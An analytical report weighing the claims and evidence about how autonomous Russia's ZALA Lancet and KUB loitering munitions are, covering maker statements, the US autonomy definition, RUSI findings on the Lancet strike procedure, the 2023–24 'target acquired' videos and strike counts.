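# How autonomous ZALA's Lancet and KUB drones are: the claims and the evidence

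## What the makers claimed, and the KUB found in Ukraine in 2022

The Lancet and the KUB are Russian loitering munitions, small drones with a built-in warhead that can wait or search over an area before they dive into a target and explode. ZALA Aero, part of the arms maker Kalashnikov since 2015, designed both. Rostec, a state holding company for defence and high technology, owns part of Kalashnikov. The KUB first appeared at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in February 2019, and the Lancet at one in Russia that June. Russian forces reportedly tried both in Syria, and they have used both in Ukraine since 2022.

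The KUB (also written KYB or KUB-BLA, and KUB-E for export) is a flying wing 1.2 metres across. It takes off from a catapult, carries 3 kilograms and flies for about half an hour. The Lancet-3 weighs 12 kilograms and flies for 40 minutes. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023), a survey of 24 such weapons, gives both drones a range of 40 kilometres.

The companies have advertised the Lancet as able to find its own targets, and many people have believed the same of the KUB. Whether each claim is right depends greatly on which part of an attack it refers to.

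### Five tasks and one definition

A drone attack involves at least five tasks, and "autonomous" can refer to any of them. Navigating means getting from the launcher to the right area, for instance by satellite positioning. Searching means scanning the ground for anything of interest. Recognising means assigning an object to a class, such as tank or howitzer, and software that does this is called automatic target recognition. Selecting means choosing one object to hit. Homing means steering onto that object at the end of the flight.

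Homing can be fairly simple, even if it looks clever on video. An image tracker, which is software that follows a marked patch of the picture from frame to frame, can do it without any information about what the patch shows. So a drone may navigate and home by itself while a person searches for, recognises and selects the target. A seller could still call that drone autonomous, which would be misleading but not strictly false.

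US policy sets a narrower test. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Watts cited the directive in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023. Navigation or homing alone does not meet this test. The directive classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they are meant to engage only the targets or target groups that an operator has chosen. Watts adds that no definition is universally accepted. The American one at least depends on who picked the target, which evidence could establish.

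A fire-and-forget missile does a lot on its own, but it falls outside the definition because it never chooses among targets. Gregory Allen, then head of the AI governance project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives the Javelin and the Stinger as examples in *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* (CSIS, May 2022). A soldier finds the tank or aircraft, locks the missile onto it and fires. The missile then processes heat images to follow the target all the way in, without anyone steering it.

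The Israeli Harpy is autonomous in the American sense. It flies to an area, searches for radar signals on frequencies its users have specified, and dives on a match without anyone approving that particular strike. It dates from the 1980s, long before modern machine learning. Whether a weapon uses AI is therefore a separate question from whether it is autonomous in that sense, and much of the confusion over the KUB came from treating the two as the same.

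### What the companies wrote in 2019

Rostec's *Kalashnikov Concern created KYB-UAV, a new high-precision unmanned attack complex* (February 2019) describes two ways of aiming the KUB. The drone flies either to "manually set target coordinates" or to "the image from the guidance target load". In another English version, published by Military.com as *New Russian UCAS Precisely Hits Ground Targets* (2019), the coordinates are "specified manually or acquired from payload targeting image".

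"Payload" here seems to mean a sensor on the drone, but the phrase leaves open who picks the object in the image, and when. An operator might mark the target on live video, or load a photograph before launch for the drone to match against what its sensor picks up. Or software might recognise a howitzer unaided. Rostec's text doesn't mention artificial intelligence or recognising anything. Its chief executive, Sergey Chemezov, promised delivery "whether the target is concealed or not", which fits coordinates better than any kind of image guidance, since a camera cannot home on something hidden from it.

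Six months later ZALA announced a different product, Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification, or AIVI. ZALA Aero's *New Technology Based on Artificial Intelligence AIVI* describes "detection and recognition of objects by class and type" on board a drone, in real time. Several cameras cover everything below the aircraft, and the software classifies more than 1,000 static and moving objects at once. ZALA claimed that this lets a drone monitor 60 times as much area in one flight. In a companion text, *Keeping up with the times*, ZALA says AIVI is meant to process flight data faster and reduce the operator's work. The uses it lists include aerial reconnaissance, rescue, and spotting fires, illegal dumps and oil spills. Neither text mentions the KUB or any weapon.

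The makers used their boldest wording for the Lancet. Kalashnikov's release of June 2019, which survives in Russian Aviation's *Kalashnikov presented precision UAV weapon system ZALA LANCET* (2019), describes it as "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target". Read literally, that covers all five tasks. But the release lists three targeting systems (coordinates, optoelectronic and combined) without explaining what a person does in any of them, and it mentions video transmission only as a way to confirm a hit. ZALA's product page, as Watts and Bode quote it, has the Lancet "autonomously locating and striking a given target", which implies that somebody gave it the target. In 2019 ZALA offered buyers no test results to support its claim of autonomy. Its later claims for a version called Izdeliye-53 went further.

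### The photographs of March 2022

In the third week of Russia's full-scale invasion, photographs of damaged KUBs began to circulate on Telegram and Twitter. WIRED's *Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare* (2022), which made the drone famous, reported that ZALA had advertised the KUB as capable of "intelligent detection and recognition of objects by class and type in real time". The wording is almost identical to that of the AIVI release.

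WIRED also noted that it was unclear whether the drone had operated in this way in Ukraine. No official source had yet verified the pictures. Two of the specialists it interviewed were also doubtful. Samuel Bendett of the think tank CNA asked how a drone could make sense of a battlefield that was confusing Russia's own ground forces. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania said that makers of loitering drones talk up their autonomy, when often the machine only corrects its flight and manoeuvres to hit a target that a human operator has identified.

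Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher affiliated with a US terrorism-studies consortium, took the claim more seriously. "That technology is here, and it's being used," he told WIRED, referring to AI combined with weapons. In *Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 March, Kallenborn (2022) wrote that the KUB could strike either using coordinates or autonomously, and that it could recognise and classify objects in real time once soldiers had uploaded an image. He concluded that analysts appeared to have spotted a killer robot on the battlefield.

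The support for this was thin. Kallenborn took the recognition claim from the Dutch peace organisation Pax, which had taken it from *Jane's International Defence Review*. His argument was also about what the KUB could do. A photograph of wreckage can show the model, but not which mode the crew used on that flight. Kallenborn himself told WIRED that outsiders may struggle to tell when a weapon has acted with full autonomy.

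### Allen's reply

Allen's CSIS article answered WIRED and the outlets that had repeated its story without the caveat. He first points out that the AIVI release never mentions the KUB, which anyone can check. This removes the main documentary support for the claim that the KUB recognises targets, because the famous quotation described another product.

Allen goes a little too far when he adds that ZALA marketed AIVI to industry and agriculture, because ZALA's list of uses begins with aerial reconnaissance. The Russian news agency TASS had already named that use when the product came out, in a report that survives as Air Recognition's *MAKS 2019* (2019). AIVI could well have had military customers. The hardware is a better reason to doubt that the KUB used AIVI. ZALA described an array of cameras that works alongside a drone's main sensor, and Rostec's KUB announcement lists no such array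 for the 1.2-metre, single-use aircraft.

Allen next discusses the "payload targeting image". A Rostec executive had called the KUB a "domestic analogue" of the Israeli Orbiter 1K. The Orbiter's operator watches video from the drone at a ground station and selects the target on the screen. The drone then stays locked on the target and flies into it. If the KUB worked the same way, it would belong in the same category as the Javelin. The executive's remark is evidence of how Rostec wanted buyers to see the KUB, but only weak evidence that the KUB has the same controls as the Orbiter. Allen says the two drones look nearly identical, but Watts and Bode list a wingspan of 2.9 metres and an endurance of two and a half hours for the Orbiter, more than twice the KUB's wingspan and five times its endurance.

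Allen's argument about training data is also inference. A neural network learns to recognise vehicles from large numbers of labelled pictures, which must resemble the images from the weapon's own sensor. Satellites photograph foreign armies every day in peacetime, but their pictures are no substitute for an attack drone's view, and attack drones seldom get near enemy vehicles before a war starts. This makes a working recognition system in early 2022 less likely, but it shows nothing about the KUB in particular. For weapons designed since then, the shortage of pictures is a weak reason to doubt that they can recognise vehicles. Allen pointed out that the war was giving Russia the chance to film Western equipment, and he quoted an unnamed Russian military source on plans to give drones a digital catalogue of NATO vehicles.

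Finally, Allen argues that Kalashnikov would have boasted if the KUB could find targets autonomously. The company was promoting the KUB hard in Russia and abroad, had bragged about its use in Ukraine, and had spoken openly in the past of seeking a "fully automated combat module" based on neural networks. This is an inference from silence, but Kalashnikov's earlier claims give it some support. Within the same few months of 2019, the company claimed autonomous target-finding for the Lancet but not for the KUB. The silence doesn't rule out a secret upgrade before the invasion, which Allen considered possible but doubtful because nobody had produced any sign of one.

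### Camera, video link or coordinates

The KUB may have had no way of seeing its target, though both sides of this argument assumed it did. In January 2024, Cranny-Evans wrote in *Russia receives improved KUB-BLA loitering munition* that analysts did not think the drone carried a camera, and that it seemed unable to change its path once it had begun its approach. In his account, the operator sets coordinates or loads an image of the target, the drone presumably flies most of the way by satellite navigation, and infrared sensors guide it at the end. He thought the KUB probably worked mostly with separate reconnaissance drones, which would look for targets.

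Other accounts differ. Watts and Bode list an electro-optical camera, based on Russian press reports, but also say that the KUB is no use against moving targets. For the export version, www1.ru's *Россия начала экспортировать дроны-камикадзе «КУБ-Э»* (2024) mentions real-time control commands, and thermal homing sensors on certain modifications. Army Recognition's *Kalashnikov to deliver KUB-E loitering munitions to an international client* also mentions real-time commands. But a radio link that carries commands to a drone need not carry a picture back, and 2024 reports on an export model are poor evidence about the drones that fell on Kyiv in March 2022. None of these accounts is based on a published teardown of those drones.

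The evidence favours the view that the KUB found in Ukraine in 2022 was guided by coordinates. Every description of the KUB includes that mode, whereas the sources disagree about the camera and none of them documents a video link for the 2022 model. Army Recognition's *Russia confirms deployment in Ukraine of new KUB loitering munition* (2024) reported that the new KUB Kalashnikov showed in April 2024 had an onboard camera, which would be odd to point out if the old one had always had one. Findings about the Lancet's camera and operator don't settle how the KUB was guided, because drones from the same maker don't necessarily use the same guidance.

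If the KUBs used in March 2022 did fly to preset coordinates, a person chose the place before launch and the drone only navigated to it. It would not have searched for, recognised or selected targets itself, so it would not have been an autonomous weapon system under the American definition. But without a video link, nobody could have seen a civilian walk into the target area and called off the dive. The operator would therefore have had less control over the last minutes of the flight than an Orbiter crew has.

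The mode with a loaded image is harder to dismiss. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the report that accompanied their catalogue, Bode and Watts (2023) take it to mean that operators preload pictures of target profiles, which the KUB then searches for. An entry in the catalogue gives an Abrams tank as an example. A drone that searched for any Abrams and struck the first match without a person checking it would meet the US definition. In the catalogue, published in April 2023, they thought both modes pointed to a human in the loop. In the report a month later, they called it unclear whether an operator assesses the matched object before the strike. The more cautious wording is right. However, the idea of profile matching comes from outside commentators, and Kalashnikov's own sentence would equally fit a photograph of one particular building.

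### The KUB since 2022

Later models have better sensors, so their autonomy needs to be assessed separately. Steering to coordinates remained the usual method for some time. The KUB-10E, a heavier version that first flew in late 2024, steers to specified satellite coordinates, according to www1.ru (2024). The KUB-2E, which Kalashnikov exhibited in Abu Dhabi in February 2025, does the same. Kalra (2025) reports in *IDEX 2025* that it needs a crew of three, can receive target coordinates from a Skat-350M reconnaissance drone, and can be fitted with an optional electro-optical sensor.

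A year later, the export model KUB-2-2E reportedly had three modes: satellite coordinates, manual control through a live camera feed, and autonomous optical targeting. In *Russia Shows Off AI-Enabled KUB-2-2E Attack Drone for Export*, Khomenko (2026) infers from the autonomous optical mode that the drone uses artificial intelligence. This doesn't necessarily follow, because an image tracker is enough for that mode if an operator marks the target first.

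Kalashnikov presented the KUB-10ME in February 2026 with a range of more than 100 kilometres. Rostec's *Kalashnikov Created Russia’s First Tactical Guided Munition* (2026) describes its "fundamental difference" as an electro-optical guidance system for hitting moving targets. Rozouvan's *Kalashnikov's Kub-10ME loitering munition ‘soon to appear on frontline'* (2026) reports that Kalashnikov's chief executive, Alan Lushnikov, told TASS in August that the drone had an AI-supported homing seeker and would soon reach the front. Read literally, this is a claim about homing, and perhaps about recognition as an aid to homing, but not that the drone selects its own target.

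Rozouvan could not establish whether the KUB-10ME needs a Skat drone to relay its signals at full range, which is the detail that would help most in judging its autonomy. An operator with a relay could still see the picture and choose the target, but without one, either somebody designates the target in advance or the software has to select it.

### What the catalogue adds on the Lancet

The evidence of a human role is better for the Lancet than for the KUB. Watts and Bode repeat the advertising, including Chemezov's statement in November 2022 that the Lancet can reconnoitre and attack autonomously, but they also report that an operator inspects the target through a live video feed before the strike. A crew can send a Lancet to coordinates, fly it manually, or use what its makers call "combined technology". According to one press account they cite, the combined mode takes the drone to a holding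 area, where its camera locates a target without human guidance. They add that the targeting software appears to suit stationary objects best. In their survey of 24 weapons, they found references to AI for the Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2 only, and none for the KUB.

They attach three warnings to the whole catalogue. Public technical information has gaps, and the authors neither used these weapons nor watched anyone test them. "Autonomy" is a politicised word, so sources are often vague and sometimes contradict one another. Even where a weapon has an autonomous function, outsiders do not know the rules under which soldiers operate it, or whether anyone has ever switched that function on. Watts told the British inquiry that outsiders generally cannot tell from open sources whether a weapon counts as autonomous, because they cannot verify the operator's part in authorising the strike.

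## How a Lancet strike is carried out: the RUSI evidence

Two papers from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, draw on more than open sources. *Mass Precision Strike* (Bronk and Watling, 2024) draws on the inspection of a Lancet-3 and on interviews with Ukrainian commanders and technical specialists, all in Ukraine in July and August 2023. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), published in August 2026, describes how Russian crews have used the Lancet since 2022. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans interviewed four specialists and two serving Ukrainians, and otherwise worked from published literature, videos and public data. They do not report examining a Lancet. The US military's European Command paid for their study.

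An ordinary strike takes two drones, the Lancet itself and a reconnaissance drone called the Z-16, which ZALA also makes.

| Step | What people decide | What the machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The Z-16's crew picks out a target | The Z-16 sends back video and coordinates |
| Launch | The Lancet's crew chooses a warhead to suit the target and launches | A catapult throws the Lancet into the air |
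| Approach | The operator steers by the video picture | The Z-16 can relay the radio signal |
| Marking | The operator marks the object to hit | Software starts to follow the marked object |
| Dive | Nobody needs to decide anything more | The Lancet steers itself onto the object |
| Result | The Z-16's operator judges the damage and may order another Lancet | The Z-16 films the impact |

### Who finds the target

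Kaushal and Cranny-Evans say the Z-16 can stay in the air for four hours and has a range of more than 75 kilometres, while the Lancet can fly for 40 minutes. The Z-16 therefore finds the target and keeps it in view until a Lancet arrives. At its top cruising speed of 110 km/h, a Lancet needs about 19 minutes to cover 35 kilometres, which uses nearly half its endurance before it could begin its own search.

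The Russian side describes the same order of events. According to ZALA's release *Russian Defense Ministry*, which relays the ministry's account, Z-16s send coordinates and video to a command post, and Lancets then strike "confirmed targets". ZALA does not say who confirms them, but presumably someone at the command post watches the video. In another release, ZALA quotes the chief of a strike team, call sign Arbalet, whose crew spotted a moving armoured vehicle with a Z-16 and then destroyed it with a loitering munition. The Conflict Intelligence Team's *Restrictions on the use of Western weaponry on Russian soil* (2024) describes a similar pattern near Kharkiv in May 2024. Russian forces could watch most of the roads there continuously, and launched once they had spotted a target.

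Software may well help the Z-16's crew notice vehicles. ZALA advertised AIVI for this kind of work in 2019. The search would then involve automatic recognition, but a person would still have to send the Lancet.

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans also mention cases in which Russian crews launched a Lancet without a Z-16, to search for a target with its own camera. This is the closest either RUSI paper comes to describing a drone that chooses its own target. They do not say, however, whether an operator or software was examining the video. They cite Russian news videos, conversations with colleagues and Ukrainians, and press coverage, but do not tie any of it to a particular flight.

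A more ordinary explanation is that an operator found the target through the Lancet's own camera. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* describes a crew of two, a ground operator who controls the drone, and a nose camera used both to identify targets by eye and to guide the attack. With that camera's picture, the operator can search for a howitzer without a Z-16. The videos also suggest that the radio link was working. A Lancet blows up at the end of its flight, so footage from its nose camera must normally have reached the ground by radio first. An operator could therefore have been watching, but the footage can't show whether the operator or software noticed the target. The press account in Watts and Bode's catalogue, in which the camera locates a target without human guidance, remains possible for some of these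 flights.

### Steering and marking

According to Bronk and Watling, a cheap first-person-view (FPV) control system guides the Lancet-3M, the version with a 5-kilogram warhead. The pilot steers by watching video from the aircraft's nose, as drone racers do. The Lancet's radio works on two frequencies and keeps a third in reserve, so a jammer has more frequencies to block. It can also carry an antenna for communicating with relay drones, because radio control otherwise works only within line of sight.

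They add that the drone has "object designation allowing for autonomous terminal homing". In other words, somebody marks an object in the picture and the drone homes in on it.

This is the most useful sentence in either paper on the Lancet's autonomy, but it has no footnote. The nearest reference to the inspected Lancet supports a different point, about how much damage the warhead does to vehicles. Bronk and Watling explain that military secrecy and commercial sensitivity often kept them from attributing what they had learned. They had handled the hardware and talked to people who fight against it, so they were better placed than anyone relying on brochures. But a reader cannot tell whether the homing claim comes from inspecting the drone's electronics, from a Ukrainian specialist or from ZALA's own documents, which they used for the price. They used the Lancet as a benchmark in discussing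 which drones Western armies should buy, and did not set out to test its autonomy. They inspected it in the summer of 2023, before the videos that started the argument about automatic recognition.

The sentence also doesn't say who or what designates the target. In August 2025, www1.ru (2025) reported a statement from ZALA's press service that targeting now happened "in a fully automatic mode", in which the operator points to the object and the Lancet holds the target itself. ZALA's release on the "confirmed targets" calls the guidance "semiautomatic", which fits that procedure better. ZALA has advertised autonomy since 2019 and has little reason to invent a job for the operator, so its description of the procedure deserves more weight than its choice of adjective.

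In the 2026 paper, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans write that "automated terminal guidance" came into use around the end of 2023, but their only reference for this is a Forbes article. RUSI therefore has only one finding of its own on the homing.

### What homing is for

A jammer drowns out the signal at a receiver. As a Lancet nears its target, it gets closer to Ukrainian jammers and further from the Russian transmitter, so the operator's commands are hardest to receive just when small corrections matter most. Flying low makes this worse, because hills and trees obstruct the signal. Bronk and Watling note that many drones can still send data when they can no longer receive any. An operator might therefore have a clear view of a howitzer but be unable to steer the drone towards it.

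Once homing begins, the drone no longer needs those commands. The operator has already marked the target, and the camera and image tracker are on board, so jamming the radio at this stage doesn't affect the steering. Smoke, netting or a wall might still defeat the homing, since the camera has to see the target.

Homing also helps against moving vehicles. Oryx's *Hit or Miss* (2022), a running record of Russian loitering-munition strikes, judged that neither the Lancet nor the KUB was designed to hit moving targets. By September 2025, ZALA (2025) was claiming a hit on a Bohdana self-propelled gun that was driving away at about 90 km/h. A vehicle at that speed covers 25 metres every second, so coordinates would be useless against it, and a pilot with a stuttering video feed would struggle to hit it. ZALA's claim is unverified. Such an improvement would require better tracking and control, but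 the drone would not need to tell a Bohdana from a lorry.

None of this amounts to selecting a target, because the operator has already done that, as a soldier does with a Javelin. The operator who marks a wooden howitzer gets a direct hit on a wooden howitzer, and Oryx found strikes on obvious decoys among the footage that Russia itself had uploaded. (Such a strike is no proof of a human choice, however. Bronk and Watling warn that image recognition without human oversight or outside data is vulnerable to decoys as well.)

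If two vehicles stand close together, or dust briefly hides the marked one, the tracking software may also follow the wrong part of the image, and the drone then hits something nobody chose. That would be a serious tracking failure, but under the American directive a Lancet used in this way is still semi-autonomous, because it is meant to engage only the object its operator marked.

Bronk and Watling use the word "autonomous" more freely than the directive does. In their discussion of regulation, they count anti-tank mines, missiles that home on radar signals, and the British Brimstone missile as autonomous weapons in principle. They do not include the Lancet among these examples, but they do describe its terminal homing, the last stretch of its flight, as autonomous.

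### Twelve seconds

How long is that last stretch? ZALA's chief designer, Alexander Zakharov, has given the Lancet's maximum diving speed as 300 km/h, which is about 83 metres per second. If the operator locks on from 1 kilometre away, then:

time = distance ÷ speed = 1,000 m ÷ 83 m/s ≈ 12 seconds

The lock distance of 1 kilometre is an assumption, as neither RUSI paper gives one. At full diving speed, the drone would cover that distance in 12 seconds. A lock at 500 metres would leave 6 seconds, and a lock at 2 kilometres would leave 24. At its cruising speed of 110 km/h, the drone would take 33 seconds to cover 1 kilometre. On the 12-second estimate, the drone would steer itself for about 1 per cent of a 19-minute flight.

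Twelve seconds is long enough for an operator to see a civilian car pull up beside the target, and probably long enough to react. However, neither RUSI paper nor any other published source establishes whether a Lancet obeys an abort command after lock-on. Bode and Watts found that makers present most loitering munitions as having an "abort/wave-off" option, which lets the operator call off the attack after launch, but this finding concerns how companies advertise such weapons in general.

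Even if the abort function exists, it needs a working radio link to the drone. Homing is most valuable to the Russians when jamming has cut that link, and the operator can't abort then. The person who chose the target may therefore have no control over the last few seconds of the strike.

### Judging the result, and counting

After the impact, the Z-16's operator checks the result and orders another strike if the first failed. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report that this had become a routine by 2024. Artillery first shelled a position to keep the Ukrainian guns there from firing or moving. Lancets, or a similar munition called the Scalpel, then followed one after another until one hit. If none did, the Russians might send up another type of drone to guide laser-homing shells. Bronk and Watling estimate that it takes two or three Lancets to destroy one target. Each additional Lancet usually requires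 a new human decision, because someone watching the Z-16's video has to judge whether the target is still worth another drone.

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite 777 Lancet strikes in 2023, with monthly counts ranging from 23 in January to 134 in August, and just over 1,800 in 2024, about 1,300 of them against artillery. Defense Mirror's *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* (2025) put the total above 4,000 by November 2025.

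The two annual figures come from LostArmour, a pro-Russian website whose users collect videos of the strikes, as Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Strikes May Have Hindered Lancet Drone Production* explains. Isegoria's blog post *The Lancet operates in a hunter-killer team* (2025) quotes the journalist David Hambling as saying that LostArmour has a "semi-official role" supplying data to ZALA. ZALA cites unnamed "open sources" for its claim (2025) that Lancets destroyed some 200 pieces of Ukrainian equipment in the first two months of that year. If those sources include LostArmour, they are not all independent of ZALA.

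A count of videos also misses every launch that nobody filmed or published, which matters most for the hit rate. www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025) treats LostArmour's 2,806 recorded uses as the number of Lancets launched, and divides them into 2,182 hits, 417 strikes with no recorded confirmation and, by subtraction, 207 others. A Lancet that lost its link and crashed would probably not appear in the count, so the true rate is likely to be lower.

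Independent checks support the reported rise in Lancet use better than the reported totals. For the Kharkiv front in May 2024, the Conflict Intelligence Team combined at least 16 Lancet strikes logged by the researcher Naalsio with 15 more videos whose locations it had worked out itself. LostArmour's figure for the Kharkiv region for the whole month was 108. The periods and areas don't match exactly, but outsiders had confirmed less than a third of that total. The team still accepted that Lancet use had risen sharply.

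The counts do not record whether each drone was flown by hand or homed in on its target, but a fall in late 2024 may offer a clue. LostArmour's monthly figure dropped from 180 in August to 81 in September and 100 in October, and November's had reached only 24 when the month was more than half over. Hambling, as quoted by Isegoria, attributes the fall to Ukrainian interceptor drones, which were bringing down few Lancets but were taking out the reconnaissance and communications drones that supported them. A munition that could find its own targets should have coped better with losing the reconnaissance drones, though losing the communications relay would still have affected it. But the reconnaissance drones also film many of the strikes, so with fewer Z-16s in the air, LostArmour's users would have had fewer videos to count even if the Russians had launched just as many Lancets.

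## The "target acquired" videos of 2023 and 2024

In 2019 ZALA advertised the Lancet as autonomous without explaining what a person would still have to do. Its chief designer, Alexander Zakharov, answered that question on Russian state television in July 2023, when the company unveiled a new drone called Izdeliye-53 ("product 53"). Three months later, videos of Lancet strikes began to show a green box around the target and a short message, and some viewers took this as proof that the drones now found targets by themselves.

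### What ZALA promised in July 2023

MEMRI's *Russian TV Report About 'Lancet' Kamikaze Drones* (2023) gives an English transcript of the programme, which Rossiya-1 broadcast on 16 July. Izdeliye-53 launches from a tube instead of a catapult, so one launcher can fire several. The reporter, Alexander Rogatkin, said the drones would share information, so that if one found a group of targets, each drone would select a target suited to its warhead.

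Zakharov said, "A person gives the command and defines only the area of attack." The person can also restrict the drone to a class of target, such as armoured vehicles, so that it does not attack pickup trucks or soldiers. Within the permitted classes, the drone chooses targets using a list of what each kind of equipment is worth. If it detects both a tank and a radar, it attacks the radar, because radars cost more. Zakharov said that ZALA had tried this in combat "without human participation".

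Taken literally, this meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon system, since nobody approves the strike on that particular radar. Zakharov also insisted that there was "no intelligence there", only algorithms and rules, but that doesn't weaken the claim, since the Harpy also follows simple rules. The hard part is telling a radar from a tank in aerial video, and the programme didn't show the drones doing this. The Kyiv Independent's *How Russia’s homegrown Lancet drone became so feared in Ukraine* points out that viewers saw the new drones folded in their tubes, one blurry launch, and an animation in place of flight footage.

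It is also unclear which drone ZALA had tested. The Kyiv Independent's version of Zakharov's remark adds "of Izdelie-53" in brackets. In MEMRI's transcript, Rogatkin had just said that ZALA had worked out the technology on the previous generation of Lancets, so Zakharov may have meant those.

### The strike near Toretsk

On 21 October 2023, Russian Telegram channels posted a video from the nose of a Lancet-type drone diving on an RM-70, a Czech-made, truck-mounted rocket launcher. The strike reportedly took place on 18 October near Toretsk, about 9 kilometres from the front line.

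Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes what appears on the screen. The operator first keeps the launcher inside a large square frame. A green border then appears around it with the words "target acquired", and the crosshair stays on the launcher until the drone hits. The Kyiv Independent translates the Russian message as "Target locked". In English, "acquired" can suggest that the drone found the launcher itself, whereas "locked" is what a crew would expect to read once the tracker had started following a target they had selected.

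Russian channels presented the clip as the combat debut of Izdeliye-53. EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia's Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* reported that this strike, and another on a DANA self-propelled howitzer a day or more later, had happened without human intervention, and that a crew now needed only to program the drone, launch it and move away. Its main source was a Telegram channel, Military Chronicles, which also said that Russia had already tested the recognition technology on ordinary Lancets in combat. The Kyiv Independent also read the message as implying that the drone had found the launcher on its own, but added that nobody had independently verified any use of Izdeliye-53 in Ukraine. Neither article mentions the large frame in which the operator first held the target.

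The claim gained credibility when the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, included it in its assessment of 28 October. According to *Russian forces use new drone that autonomously identifies targets* (Ivashkiv, 2023), the think tank wrote that Russian forces had begun using Izdeliye-53 on 21 October, that it "reportedly" had an automatic targeting system able to identify different types of target, and that they were still testing it for swarm attacks. Ivashkiv's headline omits "reportedly", as does that of Rubryka's *ISW* (2023). The video also went online on 21 October, three days after the strike, so the assessment probably relied on the video and what Russian channels wrote about it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a separate organisation, later summarised the claim as a Russian government one and added that no evidence of actual use had emerged.

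Defense Express, a Ukrainian outlet whose analysis Defence Blog reports, identified the drone in the clip as an ordinary Lancet by its two X-shaped wings of equal length. Izdeliye-53 has a single set. Defense Express thought ZALA had changed the software but not the airframe, and that the "artificial intelligence" was better image processing and tracking, which help an operator to aim. Defence Blog doesn't explain where in the clip the wings are visible, and a nose camera would be unlikely to film them. But this reading does explain the operator's frame. It also agrees with Andrii Yusov, spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence, who said on 3 November that there was no evidence that Russia was using Izdeliye-53 on a large scale, but that it was using improved Lancets.

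### The box disappears, and names appear

The box and the message appeared often in Lancet videos that autumn and winter. One lock failed in footage from late January 2024. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a Lancet-3 locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last minute and hitting a pile of debris.

On 14 February David Hambling reported in Forbes that the box and the message were missing from the Lancet videos of "the last two weeks or so". He thought the obvious conclusion was that ZALA had released "automated target recognition software" prematurely and then recalled it. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t*, published six days later, quotes his report and three specialists, who all found it plausible. One of them, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, added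 that he had seen no independent confirmation and doubted that any could exist.

The timing fits a recall, since the box vanished soon after the failure. But Hambling looked at about two weeks of videos that Russians had chosen to publish. Crews could have switched off the display, or editors could have cropped it, without any change to the drone's software.

It is also uncertain what ZALA would have been recalling. An image tracker can draw a box that moves with the target, so Breaking Defense is wrong to report that such a box would require some form of object recognition. The fault in January could have been in a tracker, and ZALA could have withdrawn that tracker. Breaking Defense more credibly says that nobody can tell from video alone whether the software was highlighting the target for the operator or steering the drone.

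By 1 March the display had changed again, as Hambling reported for Forbes. SOFX's *Russia's Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024), a short brief that lists the Forbes coverage, describes a screen that named a vehicle, such as the Leopard 2 tank or the 2S1 Gvozdika, a Soviet-designed self-propelled howitzer, instead of showing a general lock message. Only 16 days separate that date from Hambling's report of a recall, so ZALA may simply have been replacing one version of the software with another.

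The names are much better evidence of automatic target recognition than the box, because a tracker can follow a vehicle without naming it. But they do not show how often the software is right, because a publisher can pick the clips in which the name matches the vehicle. A correct name also does not establish that the vehicle is a proper target. Both armies use the Gvozdika, so a drone that attacked any Gvozdika it recognised could destroy a Russian one. SOFX suggests that the change might help the Lancet select targets without direct human intervention, but reports in the same brief that scout drones still found the target first and that the Lancet was then directed to it.

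ZALA continued to advertise the drone's intelligence. In May 2025, www1.ru (2025) reported that the company had announced a new generation of Lancets, Izdeliye-51 and Izdeliye-52, which differed from earlier models in their "intellectual abilities". Zakharov had used those names in July 2023 for the models already at the front. The www1.ru report covered a strike on an American-made HIMARS rocket launcher, for which a Z-16 had done the reconnaissance, as usual.

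### Samuel Bendett's assessments

Samuel Bendett, the CNA analyst who doubted the KUB story in March 2022, commented on the Lancet in November 2023, after the Toretsk video. He described it to the Kyiv Independent as "a relatively capable system that keeps getting improved", but did not say that it chose its targets.

Bendett's next comments were about other drones. In *How the West Can Match Russia in Drone Innovation*, published on 25 January, Bendett and Pinelis (2024) examined Russian volunteer groups that advertised AI on small drones. One group said that an operator only had to place a crosshair on a target, and its quadcopter would then calculate when to release its bombs. Bendett and Pinelis called such "point and click" claims "difficult to corroborate in the absence of proof", but thought the plans behind them "may not be that far-fetched".

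In February 2024 Breaking Defense asked Bendett about Hambling's report of a recall. "I think it's accurate," he replied. Before that report came out, he had told the magazine that "many times the technology isn't ready" and that it needed a great deal of testing. He expected both sides to use the technology more once they got it right, and said, "This is in fact technologically possible." Hambling had interviewed Bendett for the Forbes story, so Bendett's agreement is not fully independent support. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another of the three specialists, was more sceptical. She wrote that the Lancet's advertised target identification was unverified and that its use of AI was probably limited.

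In CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West*, dated 3 May 2024, Bendett wrote that the Russian military was giving loitering munitions greater capabilities "that include AI", but that "it is difficult to estimate" whether the military had really used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. Vehicle names had appeared on the Lancet's display two months earlier.

By about late 2025 he was more willing to accept that some such use was happening. In an interview with Jacobsen in *How Ukraine Became the World’s Most Recorded War*, he mentioned reports of "limited, small-scale uses of AI-enabled UAVs by both sides", in which drones carried out parts of a mission themselves "while maintaining human oversight over engagement decisions". He said that most drones on both sides were "still human-controlled", and that Russia now publishes far less about military AI than it did before 2022,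 which makes a lack of Russian statements hard to interpret.

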